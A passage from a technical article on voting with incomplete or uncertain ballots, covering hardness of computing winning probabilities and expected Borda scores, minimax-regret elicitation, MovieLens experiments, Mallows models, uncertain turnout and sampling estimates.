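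This advantage is easily lost, since the problem is NP-complete with two or more issues, even for 3-approval. The running time, though, grows steeply only with the number of candidates, not with the number of voters or issues. If voters have different weights, as shareholders do, the problem is NP-complete under Borda even with one issue and four candidates.

### Why probabilities are harder still

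A single completion in which a candidate wins is enough to show that the candidate can win. The candidate's probability of winning depends on how many completions it wins and how many there are in total. Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved in 1991 that counting the completions of a partial order is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

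A fast way to compute first-place probabilities would also give a fast way to count completions. On the four-candidate ballot, b is first with probability 3/5. With b removed, the only remaining constraint is that a is above c, so the completions are acd, adc and dac, and a is first with probability 2/3. With a also removed, c is ahead of d with probability 1/2. The ranking bacd therefore has probability 3/5 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/5. Since all completions are equally likely, there are five of them. The same steps count the completions of any partial order, so computing first-place probabilities is #P-hard.

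A candidate's probability of being first on a ballot is its expected plurality score from that ballot, so expected plurality scores are #P-hard to compute too. Ping and Stoyanovich prove this and the corresponding results for veto and *k*-approval. For veto, reversing the ballot turns the probability of being last into the probability of being first. For *k*-approval, the probability of being in place *k* is the candidate's expected *k*-approval score minus its expected (*k*−1)-approval score.

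Winning probabilities are at least as hard to compute. With a single voter, the winner under plurality or Borda is whoever the voter ranks first, so the argument above applies. In 2010, Yoram Bachrach, Nadja Betzler and Piotr Faliszewski extended the possible-winner problem to counting, as *Possible Winners in Noisy Elections* notes. They treated all completions as equally likely and, according to Ping and Stoyanovich, showed that computing the most probable winner is intractable even under plurality.

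Having many voters adds a second difficulty. Expected scores avoid it because they can be added up ballot by ballot. When Ping and Stoyanovich timed both computations under plurality, with nine candidates and one to ten voters, the time for winning probabilities grew exponentially with the number of voters. The time for expected scores grows in proportion to that number. Several common ballot forms avoid the first difficulty as well, and where exact values are impractical to compute, they can be estimated from random samples of completions.

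### Expected Borda scores

Ping and Stoyanovich left the Borda rule as an open question. A candidate's expected Borda score is one less than its average position counted from the bottom, which order theorists call its average height. On the four-candidate ballot, a has an average height of 3.2, so its expected Borda score is 2.2. Brightwell and Winkler's theorem on counting implies that expected Borda scores are #P-hard to compute too, which settles the question.

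To see why, suppose somebody had a fast method for computing them, and applied it to candidate a three times. On the ballot as it stands, a's expected score is 2.2. If the ballot also placed a above b, the score would be 3, and if it placed b above a, the score would be 5/3. The first number is the average of the other two, weighted by the probability *p* that a is above b:

2.2 = 3*p* + (5/3)(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.4.

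The method therefore gives the probability of either order for any undecided pair, so it can count the completions by settling one pair at a time. Placing a above b keeps 0.4 of the completions. Only c and d are then undecided, and placing c above d keeps half of those that remain. This leaves one completion, which is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 of the total, so there were five. A ballot with *m* candidates has at most *m*(*m* − 1)/2 undecided pairs, so the whole count would be fast.

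The equation for *p* has a unique solution only if the two added comparisons lead to different scores for a, and they always do. Lawrence Shepp's XYZ inequality, proved in 1982, implies that learning that a is above b never makes a less likely to be above any third candidate. Learning this also raises the probability that a is above b to 1, so a's expected score must rise. Voters may be able to state the pairwise probabilities behind these scores, but computing them from an arbitrary partial order is as hard as counting its completions.

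### Minimax regret: choosing without probabilities

Lu and Boutilier proposed a criterion in 2011 that needs no probabilities and is easy to compute for scoring rules. A candidate's regret in a completion is its shortfall from the top score. The criterion uses each candidate's maximum regret over all completions rather than the average, and the group elects the candidate whose maximum regret is smallest.

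If the four-candidate ballot is the only vote, the top Borda score is always 3, so a candidate's maximum regret is 3 minus its lowest possible score.

| Elected | Lowest score | Completions where this happens | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | bdac | 2 |
| b | 2 | abcd, abdc | 1 |
| c | 0 | abdc, badc, bdac | 3 |
| d | 0 | abcd, bacd | 3 |

The choice is b, which also has the highest expected score and the best chance of winning if all completions are equally likely. With more voters, the computation finds the largest lead that one candidate could have over another for each pair, completing each ballot separately as in the test for necessary winners. This takes time proportional to *nm*³ for *n* voters and *m* candidates. A candidate has a maximum regret of zero exactly when it is a necessary winner.

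Minimax regret can select a candidate that is not a possible winner. In the five-voter example, b always has two points. The worst case for b is that a or c gets all three open points and finishes with four, two more than b. If the group elects a, c might finish with four points and a with one, a shortfall of three, and the same holds with a and c exchanged. So b has the smallest maximum regret, although it cannot win. Lu and Boutilier do not regard this as a defect, because b is a compromise with a guaranteed score. For people who insist on a possible winner, they suggest choosing the possible winner with the least maximum regret.

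More seriously, the criterion ignores how likely the completions are. In the election where Ann has not compared Biden and Sanders, each can lose by one point, so both have a maximum regret of one. They would remain tied even if past data showed that Biden wins with probability 0.75. With the four-candidate ballot under plurality, all four candidates have a maximum regret of one, including c and d, which can never come first. Minimax regret suits a group that has no basis for assigning probabilities or wants a guarantee, but it discards information when the group knows something about its voters.

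### Asking the questions that matter

If the maximum regret is too large, the group can ask voters for more comparisons. Lu and Boutilier use the regret calculation to choose which voter to ask and what to ask. At each step, they take the candidate with the smallest maximum regret and the rival that could beat it by the most, then look for the question that could reduce this lead the most. They stop when the maximum regret is zero or small enough.

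On the four-candidate ballot, the candidate is b and the rival is a, so the question is whether the voter prefers b to a. Either answer settles the election, because whichever of a and b the voter prefers is then first in every remaining completion. The voter never has to compare a with d or c with d.

Lu and Boutilier tested the strategy under Borda on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and on 3,662 ballots from Ireland's 2002 election that ranked all twelve candidates in Dublin North. They took each voter's answers from the recorded ranking. One competing strategy was to ask random questions. Another was to ask the question that would reveal most about the voter's ranking, whether or not the answer affected the winner. The table shows the average number of comparisons per voter before the winner was certain.

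| Way of choosing questions | Sushi | Dublin North |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing maximum regret | 11.82 | 18.57 |
| At random | 20.63 | 31.22 |
| Revealing most about the ranking | 20.64 | 31.82 |
| Sorting each voter's full ranking | 25 | 33 |

Choosing questions to learn as much as possible about the rankings was no better than asking at random, so the reduction in questions came from concentrating on the candidates in contention. The reduction was even larger when an approximate answer was enough. In Dublin North, bringing the maximum regret down to 18 per cent of its initial value took 5.82 comparisons per voter, compared with 24.03 when questions were random.

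The advantage was smaller when each question asked for a voter's next favourite, since one such answer settles many comparisons. The regret strategy needed 3.40 of these questions per voter for sushi and 5.47 for Dublin North to determine the winner with certainty. Asking all voters for their first choice, then all for their second, and so on took 4.18 and 6.91.

Both experiments assume that voters have a complete ranking in mind and answer every question in line with it. The Dublin experiment used only the ballots that ranked all twelve candidates, about 8 per cent of the 43,942 cast, so its data favour this assumption. The savings also depend on agreement among voters. In simulated elections with 20 candidates, the strategy needed more questions as the rankings got closer to random, and when they were almost random it needed nearly all of every voter's ranking.

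## Film ratings from 6,040 people: computing the expected-score winner

Expected scores are #P-hard to compute when ballots can be arbitrary partial orders, but much easier to compute when ballots are made from ratings. Ping and Stoyanovich computed the expected-score winner for ballots made from ratings on the film website MovieLens. The candidates are 200 of the site's most frequently rated films, and the voters are 6,040 of its users.

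Each user's ratings become one ballot, in which films with equal ratings are tied and unrated films are unranked. Many pairs of films are left unordered. For example, a user who rated only three films, giving five stars to two and three stars to the other, has ordered only two of the 19,900 pairs. Ping and Stoyanovich treat all complete rankings consistent with a ballot as equally likely.

### Tied groups and chains

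On a ratings ballot, a film's chance of standing in a given place depends on only three counts: how many films the user rated, how many of those have a higher rating, and how many have the same rating, whereas in an arbitrary partial order a candidate's chance can depend on the whole pattern of comparisons.

First suppose a user rated every film, with *p* films rated higher than film x and *g* films, including x, sharing x's rating. These *g* films fill places *p* + 1 to *p* + *g* in every completion. Swapping any two of them turns one completion into another, so each is equally likely to be in any of these places. The expected score of x is therefore the average of the points for those places. For example, if a user gives films a and b the same rating and films c, d and e a shared lower rating, a and b each have an expected Borda score of (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5, and the other three each have (2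 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1.

Now take a user who rated only *k* of the *m* films and gave them all different ratings, so that they form a chain. To complete this ballot, choose *k* of the *m* places for the rated films and fill the remaining places with the unrated films in any order. Every choice of places leaves the same number of orders for the unrated films, so all choices are equally likely. Write C(*m*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* things from *m*. The *i*-th film in the chain is in place *j* if *i* − 1 of the chosen places are above *j* and *k* − *i* are below it, so

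Pr(the *i*-th film is in place *j*) = C(*j* − 1, *i* − 1) × C(*m* − *j*, *k* − *i*) / C(*m*, *k*).

There is a shortcut to the average place. The rated films leave *k* + 1 gaps: one above the top film, one below the bottom film, and one between each pair of neighbours. Each unrated film is equally likely to fall into any gap, and *i* of the gaps are above the *i*-th film. On average, *i*(*m* − *k*)/(*k* + 1) unrated films therefore stand above it, together with *i* − 1 rated ones. Its expected place is

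*i* + *i*(*m* − *k*)/(*k* + 1) = *i*(*m* + 1)/(*k* + 1),

and its expected Borda score is *m* minus this number. An unrated film is equally likely to be in any of the *m* places, so it expects the average of all the points, which is (*m* − 1)/2 under Borda.

Most MovieLens ballots need both calculations because they have tied groups and unrated films. If a tied group takes up positions 3 to 6 among the rated films, each film in it has an expected score equal to the average of the expected scores for the third to sixth films in a chain.

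With these formulas, the running time grows in proportion to *nm*² for *n* voters and *m* candidates. For MovieLens, *nm*² is about 240 million, a small task for a computer. For arbitrary partial orders, Ping and Stoyanovich use a method that inserts the candidates one at a time and tracks the positions of those that affect where later candidates can go. Its running time grows exponentially with the largest number of candidates it must track at once.

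### Five rated films out of twenty

If a user has ranked five of 20 films, the ballot has about 20 quadrillion completions, but the formulas give every expected score directly.

| Film | Expected place | Borda | 2-approval | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the five | 3.5 | 16.5 | 0.447 | 0.25 |
| Second | 7 | 13 | 0.053 | 0 |
| Third | 10.5 | 9.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Fifth | 17.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
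| Each unrated film | 10.5 | 9.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Under Borda, an unrated film gets the same expected score as the third of the five rated films. Plurality, oddly, gives an unrated film more than the second film. The second film gets nothing because the user prefers another film to it, while each unrated film gets 0.05 points because it might be the user's favourite. Under 2-approval, an unrated film gets nearly twice as much as the second film.

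These numbers follow from the assumption that an unrated film is equally likely to fall anywhere in the user's ranking. The rated films are then a random sample of all the films, and there is a 0.75 probability that the user hasn't rated their favourite. This treats the ratings as missing at random, meaning that whether somebody rates a film has nothing to do with how much they like it.

That assumption is implausible for films, since people mostly watch what they expect to enjoy. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues tested it on an online radio service in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2007). They asked users to rate songs picked at random and compared these ratings with those of songs users had chosen to rate. The random songs got far fewer high ratings, and many users said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. Watching a film takes more time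 than hearing a song, so people probably select films at least as carefully. If so, each user would on average like the films missing from their ballot less than the ones on it, and 9.5 points is too high a score for the missing films.

The error affects the choice of winner as well as the scores. Suppose 100 people each rank five of 20 films. All of them rank film X second. Forty rank film Y first, and the other 60 have not rated it. Nobody has rated film Z.

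| | Expected Borda total | Expected plurality total |
|---|---|---|
| X | 100 × 13 = 1,300 | 0 |
| Y | 40 × 16.5 + 60 × 9.5 = 1,230 | 40 × 0.25 + 60 × 0.05 = 13 |
| Z | 100 × 9.5 = 950 | 100 × 0.05 = 5 |

Under plurality, X finishes behind Z, which nobody has rated, even though everyone ranks X second among the five films they rated. If those five films were each person's five favourites, Z would get no first places.

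Under Borda, the assumption matters most for Y. The method completes each ballot without using the others, so it ignores the 40 people who put Y first when it estimates where the other 60 would rank it. If those 60 have never heard of Y and would like it as much as the 40 do, Y should get about 1,650 points and beat X. If they avoided Y because it is not their kind of film, even 1,230 points is too high. A small error could also change the winner, since Y would overtake X if the 60 people ranked it, on average, just over one place higher than the method assumes.

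The assumption overrates films that people have left unrated because they dislike them, and underrates good films that few people know. It pulls rarely rated films towards the average, which makes it hard for them to win under Borda, even if the few people who rated them like them a lot.

### Dropping films that cannot win

Expected scores add up over voters, so Ping and Stoyanovich's algorithm can process one ballot at a time. It saves work in two ways. Identical ballots give identical expected scores, so it groups them, scores each group once and multiplies by the number of voters. It also drops candidates as soon as it can show that they won't have the highest total:

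1. For each ballot, find the best and worst place each candidate could have. The best is just below all the candidates that the voter ranks above it, and the worst is just above all those that the voter ranks below it.
2. Convert these places into points and add them up over all ballots. This gives each candidate an upper and a lower bound on its expected total.
3. Drop every candidate whose upper bound is below some other candidate's lower bound.
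4. Go through the groups of identical ballots, starting with the largest. Replace each remaining candidate's best and worst points from that group with its exact expected score, and repeat step 3. Stop early if only one candidate is left.

In an example from Ping and Stoyanovich, one candidate's total lies between 5 and 15 and another's between 2 and 6. The exact scores from one more ballot narrow the ranges to 7–12 and 3–5. The second candidate's maximum is now below the first's minimum, so the algorithm drops the second and declares the first the winner.

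The shortcut never changes the winner, because an expected score always lies between the worst and best possible scores. But if the algorithm stops early, it hasn't computed the full totals, so we can't tell how close the other candidates came.

Ping and Stoyanovich measured the savings on synthetic partial orders with ten candidates. Dropping candidates never slowed the computation. It helped more when ballots contained more comparisons, and it helped most under plurality, less under 2-approval and least under Borda, probably because plurality gives tighter bounds on each candidate's score. If a voter has ranked five of 20 films, the second of those five is certain to get no points under plurality, but under Borda it could get anything from 3 to 18. Grouping ballots helped more as the number of voters grew. It probably does little for MovieLens, since two people will rarely give the same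 ratings to the same selection from 200 films.

The computation is also easy to divide among processors, because each can handle some of the voters. In a test with a million voters and ten candidates, speed rose almost in proportion to the number of parallel processes, up to 48. Ping and Stoyanovich ran this test without the step that drops candidates, which depends on running totals.

### *American Beauty* or *Star Wars*

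On the MovieLens profile, *American Beauty* is the expected-score winner under plurality and 2-approval, and the first *Star Wars* film, *A New Hope*, is the winner under Borda.

Suppose a user has rated 100 of the 200 films, with ten in the top group and 30 in the next. The formulas give these expected scores:

| Film | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| In the top group of ten | 0.05 | 189 |
| In the next group of 30 | 0 | 149 |
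| Unrated | 0.005 | 99.5 |

A place in the second group is worth about 50 points more than no rating under Borda, but less than no rating under plurality. Borda therefore rewards a film that many people rate well but not at the very top, while plurality rewards only top ratings. Plurality also gives some users more influence than others. A film in a user's top group gets *k*/200 points divided by the number of films in that group, where *k* is the number of films the user rated. A top rating therefore counts most when it comes from a user who rates many films and rarely gives the highest mark.

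The agreement between plurality and 2-approval is weaker evidence for *American Beauty* than it looks. When at least two films share a user's top rating, only those films or unrated ones can take the first two places, so every film's expected 2-approval score from that ballot is exactly twice its expected plurality score. The two rules can differ only on ballots with a single top-rated film, which are probably a minority among people who rate many films on a short scale.

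The reported running times are inconsistent. The table in the published paper gives 137 seconds for plurality, 140 for 2-approval and 344 for Borda. The text gives about 38 minutes for plurality, the same for 2-approval and around 100 minutes for Borda, all 16 to 17 times the figures in the table. An earlier manuscript by Ping and Stoyanovich contains the same mismatch. Since the ratio is similar for all three rules, the times in the text may come from an older, slower run. The computation is practical on either set of figures.

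Ping and Stoyanovich used two other real datasets:

- **Travel** contains 5,456 people's average ratings, from Google reviews, of 24 categories of European attractions. Every ballot covers all the categories, so only tied groups are left to resolve. Museums win under all three rules, and each computation took less than 0.6 seconds.
- **CrowdRank** comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. It consists of 50 separate elections, each with 20 films and 100 people, who ranked films they were familiar with. The ballots are chains. The computations took milliseconds, and Borda was the slowest rule.

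On Travel, by contrast, Borda was the fastest rule, taking 0.35 seconds, compared with 0.57 for plurality and 0.49 for 2-approval. Tests on synthetic ballots with 80 candidates may explain why. When every ballot covered all the candidates, the Borda computation got faster as the number of tied groups increased, because the algorithm could drop more candidates early. With this step switched off, the computation got slightly slower as the number of groups increased.

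These experiments measure speed, not whether the winner is a good choice. Nobody has complete rankings of the 200 films from the 6,040 users, so there is no known true winner to compare with *American Beauty* or *Star Wars*. A test of quality could start from complete rankings, such as the sushi rankings that Lu and Boutilier used, hide part of each one, and check how often the method still finds the winner. It would have to hide the items that people tend to leave out, because hiding items at random would build the method's own assumption into the test.

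### Timing the two kinds of winner

In Ping and Stoyanovich's timing comparison, the time to compute winning probabilities grew exponentially with the number of voters. They also varied the number of candidates from three to nine, with ten voters under plurality, and computing expected scores again scaled much better than computing winning probabilities. Both programs ran on 48 parallel processes. A smaller test under Borda had the same result.

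Finding winning probabilities soon takes a lot of computation, even in these elections, which are much smaller than MovieLens. An exact method that goes through the voters one by one has to keep track of every possible set of vote totals. With nine candidates under plurality, there are 43,758 possible sets for ten voters and about 3.1 million for 20. An expected-score computation keeps one running total per candidate, however many voters there are.

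The comparison covers exact methods only. A random completion of a ratings ballot is quick to draw by picking random places for the rated films, shuffling each tied group, and putting the unrated films in the remaining places in random order. Doing this for all 6,040 users a few thousand times would give a good estimate of each film's chance of winning. Ping and Stoyanovich did not report such estimates, so it remains open whether *American Beauty* is also the most probable winner under plurality. Even if it is, it could still lose in most completions if it leads by only a few expected points. The 6,040 first places average only about 30 per film, and a film with an expected 100 of them could easily end up with ten more or ten fewer.

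## Voters known only through a probability model

The MovieLens computation treated all rankings that fit a ballot as equally likely. Someone who knows more about the voters, for example from past elections, can use a probability model instead. The best-known model for rankings is the Mallows model, which Colin Mallows published in 1957. It has a central ranking and a dispersion φ between 0 and 1. A ranking's probability is proportional to φ raised to the number of pairs it orders differently from the central ranking. If φ is 0, the voter always casts the central ranking. If φ is 1, all rankings are equally likely.

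For the central ranking abc and φ = 0.5, the weights add up to 21/8, and dividing by this sum gives the probabilities.

| Ranking | Pairs ordered differently | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 0 | 1 | 8/21 |
| acb | 1 | 1/2 | 4/21 |
| bac | 1 | 1/2 | 4/21 |
| bca | 2 | 1/4 | 2/21 |
| cab | 2 | 1/4 | 2/21 |
| cba | 3 | 1/8 | 1/21 |

The probability of being ranked first is 4/7 for a, 2/7 for b and 1/7 for c. Their expected Borda scores are 10/7, 1 and 4/7, respectively.

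### Building a ranking by insertion

Twenty candidates have more than two quintillion rankings, so a table like this soon becomes impossible. A different way of generating the same probabilities avoids it. Take the candidates in their central order and insert them one at a time into a growing ranking. The *i*-th candidate goes into place *j* with probability

φ^(*i* − *j*) / (1 + φ + … + φ^(*i* − 1)).

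With φ = 0.5, b goes below a with probability 2/3 and above a with probability 1/3. Then c goes last with probability 4/7, in the middle with probability 2/7 and first with probability 1/7. The ranking cab therefore has probability 2/3 × 1/7 = 2/21, as in the table.

This works because inserting the *i*-th candidate in place *j* puts it ahead of *i* − *j* candidates that the central ranking ranks above it, which adds *i* − *j* disagreements. Later insertions never change the order of candidates already placed. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps therefore gives φ raised to the total number of disagreements, divided by a product that is the same for every ranking.

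In 2004 Jean-Paul Doignon, Aleksandar Pekeč and Michel Regenwetter generalised the procedure to the repeated insertion model, which allows any probabilities at each step. This model can describe a voter who certainly prefers a to b but might rank c anywhere, which no Mallows model can do.

Ping and Stoyanovich use the insertion procedure to compute a candidate's chance of finishing in each place. Their method tracks only that candidate:

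1. Ignore all insertions before the candidate's own.
2. When the candidate enters, record the probability of each place it could take.
3. For every later newcomer, update these probabilities. A candidate in place *k* drops to *k* + 1 if the newcomer lands in one of the first *k* places, and otherwise stays where it is.
4. After the last insertion, multiply each place's probability by its points and add up the results.

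In the example, b is inserted in place 1 with probability 1/3 and in place 2 with probability 2/3. Inserting c then pushes b down with probability 1/7 if b is in place 1, and with probability 1/7 + 2/7 = 3/7 if b is in place 2. So b finishes first with probability 1/3 × 6/7 = 2/7, second with probability 1/3 × 1/7 + 2/3 × 4/7 = 3/7, and third with probability 2/3 × 3/7 = 2/7. Its expected Borda score is 2 × 2/7 + 3/7 = 1.

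Because b's next move depends only on its current place, the method can ignore the order of the other candidates and store at most *m* numbers instead of a probability for every ranking. For *n* voters and *m* candidates, its running time grows in proportion to *nm*⁴. The update depends only on the total probability that the newcomer lands above b, so keeping running totals of these probabilities would reduce the time to *nm*³. In Ping and Stoyanovich's tests with 1,000 voters and ten candidates, the computation took less than a second, and φ had little effect on the time.

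### Combining the model with a partial ballot

If the voter also submits a partial ballot, conditioning on it removes the rankings that contradict it and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Suppose the voter in the example reports only that they prefer c to b, which had probability 1/3 under the model. The remaining rankings are acb, cab and cba, now with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

| | Expected Borda score under the Mallows model | If the three rankings are equally likely |
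|---|---|---|
| a | 10/7 | 1 |
| b | 1/7 | 1/3 |
| c | 10/7 | 5/3 |

If all completions are equally likely, c wins easily. Under the model, a and c tie at φ = 0.5. With a smaller φ, a wins because the central ranking counts for more, and with a larger φ, c wins. The same ballot can therefore produce different winners depending on φ, which has to be estimated from other data.

The insertion procedure can condition on a ballot by skipping every insertion that contradicts it. The remaining probabilities add up to the probability of the ballot, and dividing by this sum gives the conditional probabilities. This requires the tracking method that Ping and Stoyanovich also use for arbitrary partial orders. In their example, there are nine candidates, numbered in central order, and the ballot ranks 3 above 5 and 5 above 8. The procedure tracks candidate 3 until 5 is inserted, then tracks 5 until 8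 is inserted. It tracks at most one of these candidates at a time, in addition to the candidate whose score it is computing. Other ballots require tracking many candidates at once, which makes the computation slow.

Ballots that sort all the candidates into tied groups are easier to handle. Such a ballot fixes the order of any two candidates from different groups, so all its completions disagree with the model's reference ranking on the same number of those pairs. The completions differ only in how they order candidates within each group, so each group follows its own small Mallows model, independently of the others. This argument fails when a ballot leaves candidates out, as the MovieLens ballots do, because an unrated film can stand above, between or below the groups. For such ballots under a Mallows model, Ping and Stoyanovich have only the slower tracking method.

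### The cost of ignoring voters' uncertainty

Most elections record one ranking per voter and ignore how sure the voter is. Suppose one voter is certain of the ranking abc, and two others follow a Mallows model with central ranking bac and φ = 0.8. If the central rankings are counted as firm votes, b wins under the Borda rule with 5 points to a's 4. If expected scores are used instead, a wins with 4 points to b's 3.30 or so. Each unsure voter gives b an expected lead of only about 0.15 points over a, while the certain voter gives a a lead of a full point.

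Procaccia and Shah measure this loss for collective rankings, which they judge by the expected number of disagreements with the voters' actual rankings. They assume that each voter reports a central ranking and that rankings further from it are never more likely than closer ones. They prove that choosing the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the reported votes gives at most three times as many expected disagreements as the best possible ranking. To see why, let K be the number of disagreements between the chosen ranking and the reported ones, and X the expected number between the reported and the actual ones. The chosen ranking then has at most K + X expected disagreements with the actual rankings, while any ranking has at least X and at least K − X. The ratio of K + X to the larger of these lower bounds is greatest when K = 2X, where it is 3. Some elections come arbitrarily close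 to this factor.

On realistic data the loss was much smaller. Procaccia and Shah took five collections of real rankings, including rankings of sushi and of Netflix films, and turned each ranking into a Mallows model with a random φ. Ignoring the uncertainty increased the expected number of disagreements by at most about 1 per cent. But many disagreements are unavoidable, because every ranking must go against some voters. When Procaccia and Shah subtracted a lower bound on the unavoidable disagreements, the percentage increase was often infinite, because the best ranking had none left and the ranking that ignored uncertainty still had some. The uncertainty in these tests was simulated, because Procaccia and Shah had no data on how sure people were of their rankings.

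Even if all voters are equally unsure, it is not always enough to use their central rankings. Suppose x is *g* places above y in a voter's central ranking. When φ is close to 1, the probability that the voter prefers x to y is approximately

1/2 + (1 − φ) × (1/12 + *g*/6).

A voter whose central ranking places x far above y is therefore more likely to prefer x than one whose central ranking places them next to each other. Added up across voters, these distances give the difference between the Borda totals of x and y. This is why Procaccia and Shah find that, when voters are very unsure, the best collective ranking depends on the Borda totals of the central rankings as well as the number of disagreements with them.

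### Winning probabilities from lists of rankings

A voter's uncertainty can also take the form of a short list of possible rankings with a probability for each. Hazon, Aumann and colleagues (2012), in *On the evaluation of election outcomes under uncertainty*, study winning probabilities in this setting. They give an example with three voters and four candidates:

- The first voter casts abcd with probability 1/3, bacd with probability 1/2 and cabd with probability 1/6.
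- The second casts dbac with probability 3/4 and bacd with probability 1/4.
- The third casts dbca with probability 9/10 and cadb with probability 1/10.

Ties are broken at random.

| | Expected plurality score | Chance of winning under plurality | Expected Borda score | Chance of winning under Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.33 | 0.036 | 3.78 | 0.058 |
| b | 0.75 | 0.178 | 6.38 | 0.700 |
| c | 0.27 | 0.053 | 2.78 | 0.017 |
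| d | 1.65 | 0.733 | 5.05 | 0.225 |

Under each rule, the candidate with the highest expected score is also the most likely to win. Below first place, the order by expected score can differ from the order by chance of winning. Under plurality, a has a higher expected score than c but a lower chance of winning.

The expected scores depend only on the seven entries in the three lists, while the chances of winning depend on the twelve combinations of one ranking from each list. With 100 voters and two possible rankings each, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

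Hazon and colleagues prove that winning probabilities are #P-hard to compute from such lists if the number of candidates can grow, even under plurality. Their proof counts the ways of giving *r* workers *r* different jobs when each worker can do only some of the jobs. Each worker becomes a voter and each job a candidate, and two extra candidates, *a* and a spare, each get one certain vote. A worker votes for each job they can do with probability 1/*r*, and for the spare with the remaining probability. Candidate *a* always has exactly one vote, so it wins or ties exactly when no other candidate gets two, which means that every worker has voted for a different job. Each complete assignment has probability (1/*r*)^*r*, so multiplying *a*'s winning probability by *r*^*r* gives the number of assignments, and counting these is #P-complete.

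With a fixed number of candidates, however, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. The winner depends only on the candidates' total scores, and many combinations of rankings give the same totals. Hazon and colleagues' algorithm goes through the voters one by one, keeping a table of all totals reached so far and the probability of each. When different combinations of rankings lead to the same totals, it sums their probabilities.

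Ping and Stoyanovich's claim that the time to find the most probable winner grows exponentially with the number of voters is therefore too strong when the number of candidates is fixed. Their program adapted Hazon and colleagues' algorithm. Under plurality with nine candidates, adding a second voter multiplies the number of possible totals by 5, adding a tenth multiplies it by 1.8, and adding a 101st multiplies it by only 1.08. Exponential growth would keep this factor constant. The two kinds of growth can look similar over the one to ten voters in their timings. Their program also went through every completion of each voter's partial order, which makes each voter slower to process but doesn't make the time exponential in the number of voters.

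Hazon and colleagues tested how many voters their program could handle under plurality before it filled eight gigabytes of memory. Each voter had two possible favourites, which were adjacent in a fixed order of the candidates.

| Candidates | Voters | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,100 | 31 hours |
| 5 | 400 | 94 hours |
| 6 | 140 | 79 minutes |
| 7 | 100 | 63 minutes |

An algorithm whose running time doubled with each added voter could not have handled 1,100 voters. Expected scores are still much more practical, because computing them doesn't require tracking every possible set of plurality totals, of which there can be up to 352 billion with nine candidates and 100 voters.

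### Voters who may not turn up

Uncertain turnout changes which winning probabilities are easy to compute. In Imber and Kimelfeld's model, every ranking is known, but each voter has their own probability of turning up, independently of the others. The earlier paper *Possible Winners in Noisy Elections* covered the case in which all voters are equally likely to turn up and left individual probabilities for later work.

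Under plurality, winning probabilities are now easy to compute for any number of candidates. Each voter can add a vote to only one candidate, so the candidates' totals are independent. The probability that c wins or shares the win is

the sum, over every number *s*, of Pr(c gets *s* votes) × the product of Pr(y gets at most *s* votes) over all rivals y.

Going through a candidate's supporters one by one gives the probabilities for that candidate's total. This method fails when rankings are uncertain, because a vote that doesn't go to one candidate goes to another.

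The two criteria can still disagree. Suppose ten people support a, each with a 0.1 probability of voting, and one person supports b, with a 0.9 probability of voting. The expected number of votes is 1.0 for a and 0.9 for b, but b has a 0.697 probability of winning or tying, compared with 0.686 for a. If ties are broken at random, b wins with probability 0.506 and a with probability 0.494.

Under rules that give points to several candidates per ballot, the candidates' totals are no longer independent. Imber and Kimelfeld prove that winning probabilities are #P-hard to compute under Borda and under *k*-approval for every *k* above 1. For 2-approval, they turn each edge of a network into a voter who approves of its two endpoints and votes with probability 1/2. The candidate of interest has exactly one point, so it wins or ties for first only if no two edges whose voters vote share an endpoint.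 Computing the probability that it does so therefore gives the number of such sets of edges, which is #P-hard to count. By contrast, computing a candidate's expected score only requires multiplying the points each voter would give by that voter's probability of voting, then adding the results.

### Estimating winning probabilities

When the exact calculation takes too long, the alternative, as with the MovieLens ballots, is to simulate the election by drawing a random ranking for each voter. After *t* simulations, a candidate's share of the wins estimates its winning probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the estimate is off by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2*t*ε²). An error below 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence therefore requires

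*t* = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,450 simulated elections.

This number of simulations is the same for ten voters and ten million, although each simulation takes longer when there are more voters. It is enough to estimate one candidate's chances. About 45,000 simulations are enough to estimate the chances of all 200 MovieLens films, with the same guarantee holding for every film at once.

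Hazon and colleagues use the normal approximation, which needs fewer simulations. Their formula gives 9,604 simulations in the worst case, when the true probability is one half. Their table lists 6,764, which corresponds to 90 per cent confidence rather than the stated 95.

An estimate that can be off by 0.01 is no use for a candidate whose chance of winning is 0.001. Estimating that chance to within a tenth of its value would take about 384,000 simulations, and the number grows as the chance gets smaller. Kenig and Kimelfeld (2019), in *Approximate Inference of Outcomes in Probabilistic Elections*, point out that this kind of relative accuracy matters for conditional probabilities, such as a candidate's chance of winning if the favourite loses. No efficient method can guarantee it for winning probabilities in general, unless NP-complete problems have fast solutions. Such a method would have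 to distinguish a tiny probability from zero, and deciding whether a candidate can win at all is NP-complete.

The probability of losing is easier to estimate. A candidate loses if at least one rival finishes ahead of it, and each rival can be handled separately. Suppose the voters are independent and it is possible to compute each rival's chance of finishing ahead of c. The estimate then goes as follows:

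1. Pick a rival at random, with probability proportional to its chance of finishing ahead of c.
2. Simulate an election in which that rival does finish ahead of c.
3. Count how many rivals are ahead of c in this election, and record one divided by that number.
4. Repeat, average the recorded numbers, and multiply by the sum of the rivals' chances.

The sum in step 4 counts an election more than once when several rivals beat c, and step 3 corrects for this. With *m* candidates, every recorded number is at least 1/(*m* − 1), so the estimate never depends on a rare event turning up in the samples. Richard Karp, Michael Luby and Neal Madras developed this technique for other counting problems in 1989. *Approximate Inference of Outcomes in Probabilistic Elections* gives efficient estimates of losing probabilities for partial ballots with equally likely completions and for the Mallows and repeated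 insertion models. Imber and Kimelfeld apply the technique to uncertain turnout. The technique can estimate a strong favourite's small chance of losing but not an outsider's small chance of winning.

### When votes are evidence of a true ranking

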